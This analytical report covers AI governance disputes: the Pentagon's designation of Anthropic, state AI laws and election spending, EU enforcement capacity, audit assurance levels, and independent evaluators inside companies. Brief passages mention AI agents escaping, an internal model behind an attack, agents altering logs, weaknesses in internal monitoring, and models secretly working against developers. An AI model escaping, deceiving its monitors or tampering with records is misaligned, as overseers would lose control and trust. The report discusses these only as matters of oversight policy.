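| Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes | No, a later one was enough |

The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

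The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the wording of the two laws doesn't explain why. One reason may be that Lin was also reviewing much broader measures. A department that only wanted a supplier with different terms didn't need to stop its contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, or to have every other agency drop it. The measures before the D.C. Circuit concerned the department's own systems and contracts, so a dispute over terms is a more believable explanation for them.

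### The government's side

The government's case is stronger than the angry posts make it look. A military has to know that its software will work in the middle of an operation, and officials, unlike developers, answer to voters for how the country fights. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only brief supporting the government in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But it argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

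Anthropic's restrictions could also affect Pentagon contractors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, asked on television who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", and said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. His list is longer than the two restrictions in the court record, but even those two could be a problem for a contractor whose product comes close to one of them.

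Government lawyers also told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. AI is hard to inspect for the same reason. If officials can't check what a developer has trained its model to refuse, they have to trust the developer, which is difficult during a public quarrel. But the argument applies equally to the rivals from which the Pentagon kept buying, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

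All this is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which it was always free to do. It is also a fair reason to keep Claude out of contractors' military work, at least until the department can test for unwanted refusals. But it can't justify cutting a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the military, and Lin's ruling is most persuasive on that point.

### What the lawsuits achieved

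On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

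On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that an appeals court had confirmed it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the exchange. He was right about the designation the D.C. Circuit upheld, but he did not mention the one Lin had struck down.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from its contractors' military work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't cover other agencies or unrelated business, but its effect may be wider in practice. National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether because they can't tell whether, say, an accounting tool that runs on Claude counts as part of a military contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that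 the government only had to win once to create this risk.

Anthropic could afford to fight because it earned little from government contracts, consumers rushed to Claude after the ban, and its market value was close to $2 trillion on its first day of trading. The export order against Fable 5 gave it a much stronger reason to negotiate, because the order affected every customer. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the military might have accepted Hegseth's terms before the deadline.

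Courts protected Anthropic from the broadest measures within three weeks of its suit, but the litigation set a precedent that could hurt other companies. National Law Review warns that the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could cover any software supplier that can send an update or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, Anthropic's suit will have turned a doubtful use of one law into an established power. Safety regulators want developers to train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a government buyer could now treat such training as a security risk. Developers may conclude from the two rulings that criticising the government is safer than building limits into a product the government buys.

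### State laws and attempts to override them

Developers can also try to change a law before anyone enforces it. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down and to undergo a yearly outside audit. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and not on how risky their uses were.

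A year later, after a group of experts advised him, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require yearly audits or the ability to shut a model down, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

Lobbying helped produce a law that much of the industry could accept, but California ended up with few means to check what developers report. If a serious incident exposes this weakness, lawmakers may well return to the stricter ideas in SB 1047 and be less willing to compromise on them.

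Opponents of state regulation also turned to the federal government, because Congress can pre-empt, or override, state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. That December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so his administration still has to persuade judges to strike the laws down or Congress to override them.

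New York's governor signed her state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in the same month, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it while asking for a federal law. A developer can sincerely prefer one national standard to fifty different ones. Whether federal pre-emption weakens oversight depends on what Congress replaces the state laws with, and the ban proposed in 2025 would have replaced them with almost nothing for a decade.

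### Money in the 2026 elections

Pre-emption is also the main point of disagreement between the AI industry's political spending groups, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting. These groups are super PACs and their affiliates. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and a few races were still undecided when it appeared.

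| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | The investor Marc Andreessen and other technology executives | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also funds Leading the Future. AI developers and their leaders therefore fund both sides of the dispute over regulation, and in 2026 Anthropic did much more to support regulation than make statements. The laws Anthropic has endorsed apply to Anthropic too, though it may partly want rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

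Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, which makes its success rate less impressive. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary after the network spent $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain his defeat. But a legislator elsewhere who is considering an AI law may remember only that the last person to propose one faced an $8 million campaign. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, believes the campaign was meant to intimidate legislators in this way.

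The industry did worse in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts twelve competitive races with cryptocurrency or AI super PAC spending that had a result by the next morning. The super PACs' side lost nine of them, and across all twelve they had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These results may reflect cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending, because one crypto group, Fairshake, spent $166 million on the elections. The clearest failure for AI money was in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state where Senator Darline Graham lost. NDTV Profit puts the spending on her behalf at more than $4.1 million, while Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, give $4.8 million.

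Voters had turned against the AI industry, with two-thirds telling exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes how anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. Some donors seem to have noticed this hostility before election day. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation in September, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the super PACs were already changing tactics in October.

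The spending may not have caused the backlash. Democrats won in many places for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company's donations probably matter less to voters than a nearby data centre. But the spending gave candidates an opponent to campaign against, and some of them now want to use their new powers. Miller and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey's promise of so many subpoenas that technology executives will have to plant new forests for the paper. A congressional subpoena is a legally binding demand for information, so spending meant to avoid oversight may have led to more of it.

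Parker's compliance trap depends on public indifference, but American voters now appear to take AI seriously enough to make lobbying for weaker regulation riskier. But the industry group Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and Trump can veto any bill a Democratic Congress passes until then.

### Safety tools that weaken oversight

Companies can influence regulation through engineering as well as politics. The paper *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that tools which companies present as protecting the public can also protect the companies from regulators. It describes two ways this happens. Privacy techniques, such as encryption or training on artificial data instead of personal records, can put an activity outside existing data rules. Practices such as safety evaluations can persuade lawmakers that voluntary standards, which the industry controls, are enough.

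The first claim is plausible and doesn't require bad faith. A company that encrypts its users' conversations so that it can't read them protects their privacy, but it also can't give them to an inspector. Regulators should ask what evidence the encryption makes unavailable and whether the company could supply something else, such as totals that don't identify anyone, rather than treat the encryption as evasion.

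Recent events give mixed support to the second claim. Anthropic's new classifier helped persuade the government to lift its order against Fable 5, which fits the paper's account. But SB 53 made compulsory the safety policies that leading developers had been writing voluntarily. If the developers wrote those policies to prevent legislation, they failed, because the policies gave legislators a model to copy. The paper's defenders could reply that the developers had written the first draft of their own regulation, and the law's lack of compulsory audits gives that reply some support.

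A weakness of the argument is that almost any safety measure can fit it. Under it, a company that builds no safeguards is reckless, and one that builds good safeguards is trying to avoid regulation. A more useful test is whether the company lets outsiders check the tool and accepts a binding rule on the same subject. A developer that publishes its own evaluations but opposes any outside evaluation fits the paper's description well, while one that supports compulsory testing fits it poorly, even if its tools also improve its reputation.

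### Washington and European enforcement

When a regulator and a developer are in different countries, the developer's home government may join the dispute, whether or not the developer asks it to. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so nearly every serious measure by the European Commission affects a company that the US government may want to defend.

In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion the next month for abusing its position in online advertising, Trump threatened a trade investigation to cancel out the penalty. In December, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, the US trade representative named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral.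 The State Department also banned Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's technology laws, from entering the United States.

The Commission has since fined Google another €890 million. That is a small sum for Google, and small compared with the tariffs Washington can threaten. The EU exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024. If trade stayed the same, one extra percentage point of tariff would come to about €5.3 billion a year, roughly six times the fine. European carmakers and their American customers would bear much of this, although they have no part in the dispute. They might then press the Commission to relent, at no cost to Google.

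There is some evidence that the pressure affects the Commission's timing. Its trade commissioner reportedly held up the €2.95 billion fine for several days while the EU waited for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. The Commission then imposed the fine anyway. In November 2025 it also proposed postponing some of the AI Act's duties. Washington welcomed the proposal, but many European companies had been asking for a delay too, so it is unclear how much American pressure contributed.

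The later fines suggest that threats have not stopped enforcement. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also took effect on schedule in August 2026, and it is reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. But nobody outside the Commission knows which cases it decided not to open, or which fines would have been larger without the threats, so the list of penalties can't show how well the threats worked.

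Help from Washington may also create problems for the developers. Once a fine becomes part of a trade dispute, the company can't end that dispute by complying, and European officials may find it harder to compromise without appearing to give in to Trump. Anthropic would be in an especially odd position, because the same government that might defend it against Brussels calls it a national security risk at home. The Commission could quote the Pentagon to justify closer scrutiny of the company.

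## Judging when oversight will escalate

Before a regulator uses one of its powers, it has to guess how the developer will react. The Commission faces this problem with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it received conflicting advice even before it could enforce the rules.

### The dispute over early enforcement

On 9 July 2026, just over three weeks before the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect, seven European organisations, including the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, urged the Commission in an open letter to use those powers. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* names other signatories, including Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes the letter's warning that the regime's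 credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances".

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, another organisation behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Commission to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Her argument assumes that companies are still deciding how much effort the Act deserves, and that they judge this more by what the regulator does than by what the law allows it to do. Christoph (2026) reasons similarly in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the AI Office doesn't want a confrontation.

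On its help page for the Act, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough. This approach works only if developers are reasonably frank and officials notice when they aren't. It is doubtful that officials would notice, since the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO, Virkkunen has also said that companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents.

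The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, so the Office did get tougher with companies that didn't engage. The letter didn't demand fines regardless of the facts. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon the Commission should open formal proceedings against companies that do answer.

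Industry's published complaints are mostly about unclear rules and unfinished standards, rather than the early penalties that some critics say harden companies' positions. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that nearly 50 chief executives asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the Act because "unclear, overlapping" rules could harm Europe's competitiveness. European Digital SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* asked the Commission to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI because the technical standards weren't ready.

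The claim about hardening therefore relies on research into defiance, such as Murphy's work on Australian taxpayers. It depends on two assumptions, that a company would have complied if the regulator had been patient and that the company will see an early penalty as unfair. Unclear rules make the second assumption more plausible, since a company can easily resent a fine for breaking a rule it didn't understand. But the industry isn't united. The same alliance of small technology companies complained in July 2026 that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face attack with silence. Its members may want more time for themselves and firmer supervision of the large developers whose models they use.

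### Evidence from other EU laws

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the European Commission opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but it fined none of them in the first year. Christoph says that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. He gives no compliance figures from before and after, so this is an informed impression.

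Individual cases support different conclusions. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok stopped them in the EU within days and made a binding commitment that August not to bring them back. The Commission fined X about two years after opening its case, and the US government responded with threats against European companies. TikTok had to give up only one feature of a minor app, so its quick compliance may not help much in predicting how companies will respond to larger demands.

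The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is a weaker guide. Critics blame its slow enforcement partly on the division of work among 27 national authorities, some of them short of resources. Christoph points out that the AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission enforces the rules for them itself. In at least one early case, France's data protection authority fined Google €50 million eight months after the GDPR took effect. Google appealed and lost but did not escalate the dispute, although €50 million is very little to a company of its size.

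The August requests could provide better evidence. Anyone can count how many of the companies without a training-data summary publish one after the Commission's formal request. If most do, the request probably persuaded companies that informal contact had not. A careful study would also compare the recipients with similar companies that received no request, and check whether the recipients became less open afterwards, for instance by answering later questions more narrowly. But a summary takes little work to produce, so companies might respond differently to a demand to delay a model. The dialogues would be much harder for outsiders to assess, since little about them becomes public.

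### What a unit of 36 people can check

An early start would also strain a small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in late July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. Pisonero Hernández cites Virkkunen's figure of more than 40 people in the safety unit. The team counts may come from different dates, but each is a few dozen people.

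Suppose a unit of 36 people works 44 weeks a year, spending half of that time evaluating models and the rest on incident reports, guidance and correspondence. That leaves 792 person-weeks for evaluations, enough each year for 33 basic evaluations that take four people six weeks, or nine thorough ones that take eight people ten weeks. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the unit could examine a few developers well but couldn't check every release. Touzet draws a similar conclusion from the small staff and wants the Office to concentrate on the most capable models.

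Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They can probably judge better whether a model can break into a computer than whether it can help someone make a pathogen. They can also check more easily whether a report is complete than whether it is true. The November open letter that Uuk described gives claims about computing power and test results as examples of what the EU should be able to verify.

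The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* cites three academics at the University of Groningen who warned that the EU AI Office might lack trained experts when the rules became enforceable. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, had started with more than twice the Office's budget and had hired at least two of the Office's staff.

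The Commission is getting more people to enforce the AI Act, though some of the posts depend on money that the EU hasn't approved. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* mentions the scientific panel's 60 members, a new chief scientific adviser and plans for about 40 new posts. Soares reports that the Commission's request for 38 additional employees still needs approval in the 2027 budget. According to Christoph, the campaign group Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The group also co-wrote the November letter, so it isn't neutral on how much enforcement Europe needs.

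A threat that the regulator can't carry out may provoke a developer without deterring it. Suppose the Commission threatens a fine of €600 million, but the developer thinks the Commission's small team has only a 1 in 20 chance of winning the case. The expected fine is then €30 million, and a developer that would lose €100 million by delaying a release will release on schedule. Its managers will still feel accused, hire lawyers and tell staff to stop volunteering information.

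The Commission may be stronger than its staff numbers suggest. Formal proceedings can worry investors and customers long before anyone proves anything, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November. But this pressure also hurts developers that have complied, and a wrongly accused developer could lose money even if the Commission later drops the case.

Developers must also guess whether the Commission is willing to use the staff it has. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) finds the AI Office's use of its powers difficult to predict, though it notes that the EU's data protection and fundamental rights bodies want strong enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to step up regulation because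 of the economic and geopolitical drawbacks if other countries don't follow. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. A developer that reads this may reasonably expect the Commission to hesitate, which makes miscalculation on both sides more likely.

### Koonin's objection to ordinary enforcement

A larger staff won't help much if it has nothing reliable to check. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that the kind of inspection that works for nuclear weapons won't work for AI development. Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, compares how easily outsiders can detect three kinds of project. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and rare materials, and their tests shake the ground. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for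 dangerous sequences. A data centre training an AI model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. Researchers publish the methods, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it in seconds.

He also argues that supervisors have less leverage over AI developers than over banks, which need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its model for anyone to use. If he is right, strict enforcement mainly burdens the developers that cooperate and does little about the rest.

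The verification argument is strong for undeclared projects but much weaker for a known company. An inspector at OpenAI has to establish whether the company's records match what it did, not find a secret laboratory, and she can ask for files, interview staff and run her own tests. She could read the most sensitive files on site, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supports the Commission's broad powers of access to models because they would help the Commission scrutinise those models. Koonin's example of hidden training is also fairly small, a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster, whereas the leading developers use more than 100,000 chips at a time.

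Redwood Research argues that American developers can't leave, which answers part of the argument about leverage. But developers could also threaten to publish a model, which no regulator can undo. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to make this threat because they would be giving away what they sell. Developers that already publish their models are a greater concern. CeSIA notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American ones, without publishing a safety evaluation.

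Koonin accepts much of the case for domestic inspection. He would require US developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them in confidence, although he warns that detailed record-keeping can turn into "compliance theater". He also sees merit in examiners who stay in regular contact with a developer and can demand fixes before a crisis. He rejects approval before release and doubts that any country can restrain AI development worldwide.

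Auditors and Koonin could therefore agree that regulators should demand things an inspector can check. A developer and a regulator can argue indefinitely over whether the developer has proved that a model is safe. It is much easier to judge whether the developer has handed over the complete log of a particular test, provided that the developer's own agents haven't altered the log.

### Conditions that raise or lower the risk

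The following conditions seem to affect whether a developer accepts or resists a measure. Each has a plausible source, but nobody has tested them together.

1. A clear demand lowers the risk. The European Digital SME Alliance's complaint about missing standards is a complaint about clarity, and even basic duties under the AI Act can be confusing. Virkkunen says in the ECO interview that developers of very capable models must have outside experts test them, while CeSIA says that the Act requires no independent evaluation. The Act itself tells developers to evaluate their models, and the voluntary Code of Practice adds outside evaluators, with exceptions.
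2. The risk falls if both sides can check the facts. CeSIA contrasts AI with aviation, where a failure that could destroy a large aircraft has to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours and a public agency verifies this. AI developers set their own limits for acceptable risk, so a regulator has to dispute the limit as well as the result.
3. Delay is more dangerous where rivals can use it to get ahead, as the *International AI Safety Report* observed. A developer in a close race has more reason to resist a slow inspection.
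4. Demands that expose secrets raise the risk. Koonin makes confidentiality part of his own proposal for government access to company records.
5. Distrust of the regulator's motives raises it too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. A developer that believes this will expect little from cooperation.
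6. A fair and quick appeal lowers the risk. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sees the emergency restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as evidence of a need for predictable procedures and expert review.

Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 make a useful comparison because the company and the administration were the same.

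| Condition | Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Clear about what it restricted, unclear about what would end it | Clear |
| Ease of proof | Fairly easy: both sides could try the bypass and test the fix | Hard: the department said it couldn't evaluate the model as it would hardware |
| Cost of delay | Very high: Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone | Bearable: government contracts brought in little of its revenue |
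| Exposure of secrets | Probably low | Low: the dispute was about contract terms |
| Trust | Poor | Poor |
| Appeal | Possible, but Anthropic negotiated instead | Anthropic used two courts, and one soon blocked the broadest measures |
| **Result** | **Settled in 18 days** | **Still in court after nine months** |

The list doesn't explain especially well why the two disputes ended differently. Trust was poor and secrets mattered little in both. The difference in clarity is the opposite of what the list predicts, since the Pentagon's demand was the clearer one and Anthropic refused it because it understood exactly what the demand meant. The list may also need to include whether the developer can comply without abandoning something it regards as a principle. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 without doing so.

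Ease of proof fits the results better. Cost of delay fits only with a qualification, because competition gives a developer a reason to resist a slow inspection but a reason to settle once its product is off the market. A regulator should therefore ask who loses money while the dispute continues. Access to a court also had a mixed effect, since it prolonged the Pentagon dispute but stopped some of the government's harshest measures.

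Two cases can't validate such a list, particularly when both involve the same company and anyone filling in the table already knows how they ended. A fair test would rate the conditions in advance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission could open proceedings in December or January, which would allow such a test. The scope of the research exemption is unclear, the facts are hard to prove, and evaluators might ask for model weights. The products would probably stay on sale during the proceedings, and the companies could appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. On these ratings, the list predicts a long legal argument about the Commission's authority. If both companies instead offer binding commitments within a few weeks, that prediction will have been wrong.

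## Measures that reduce escalation

Before any dispute begins, a regulator can reduce a developer's reasons to resist by protecting its secrets, explaining what the regulator wants and making mistakes easier to admit. But these measures also benefit a developer with something to hide, so each of them can weaken oversight.

### Audits that protect secrets

A developer that fears a leak may resist an inspection even if it has complied with the rules. Brundage and colleagues propose matching an auditor's access to the risk and to how certain the conclusion must be. They define four AI Assurance Levels and estimate the cost of each, though they call the estimates very uncertain.

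| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Also samples of logs, records of computing power, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample |
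| High | Years, several million dollars a year | Also the inner workings of every model, internal messages about safety, and anything else the auditor asks for | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and the hardware, with unannounced visits by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to cheat; chips altered before delivery |

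The best audits so far have reached the limited level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the moderate level to be possible by mid-2026, but considered the high level very difficult and the very high level infeasible.

Under one proposed framework, audits involve "active collaboration", and the company can fix problems before the results come out. At the limited level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At the moderate level, they check it against direct evidence but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Only the very high level is meant for a developer determined to cheat. A regulator in an escalating dispute would need an audit at that level, which nobody can yet perform. This is a good reason to begin audits while relations are still friendly.

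Brundage and colleagues also propose that an independent mediator quickly settle disputes about how much the auditor may ask for. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, and the company could take the disagreement to arbitration. A refusal would therefore damage the company's report without anyone imposing a fine.

Auditors can read the most sensitive files on site, and they can also work on monitored devices that the company issues. Software can also let auditors test a system without seeing the company's secrets or showing the company their tests. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this kind of software, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

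A developer also has to trust the auditor's security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). But METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer that raises such incidents may have a real concern about security rather than an excuse.

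Audits lose rigour mainly when their scope is too narrow. An audit of a company's best-known product can be accurate and still miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products could have missed it.

### Evaluators inside the company

After the incidents of summer 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. If the evaluators are credible, a regulator has less reason to assume the worst when a company's answers are incomplete.

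The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about who would decide what to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which would protect secrets but also discourage staff from speaking freely.

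Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. A week later it gave six METR employees access to its systems. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most detailed public terms are those for Apollo Research, which will study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers.

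| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Pre-approved employees; with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
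| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* describes the terms for METR, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms on conversations with staff. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

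OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

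In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire but points out that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will examine one large training run, less than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand and correct their models, so its work seems closer to consulting than to inspection.

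Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and half-remembered remarks, but it also means that if an employee describes a problem that left no written record, the problem can't go in the report without the company's cooperation. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

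Employees also have to believe they can speak safely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be reluctant to tell an evaluator anything without approval.

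It is too early to know whether evaluators inside companies reduce conflict with regulators. METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had reviewed earlier reports without employee-like access. The evidence that outsiders find real problems quickly is better. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system within three weeks.

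A small investigating team can still miss a great deal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the researchers described these limits themselves.

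Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners permanently in large banks, but METR is less independent than those examiners. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't choose who comes. METR depends on Anthropic for its access and has no power to order a correction. Regulators could make better use of the evaluators by reading their unredacted reports, which Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases. But a developer that expected this might tell the evaluators less.

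### Protection for early disclosure

Developers may hide an incident to avoid a fine, and regulators then become more suspicious when it comes out. Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood the approach instructions, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at other airlines.

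The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the next year.

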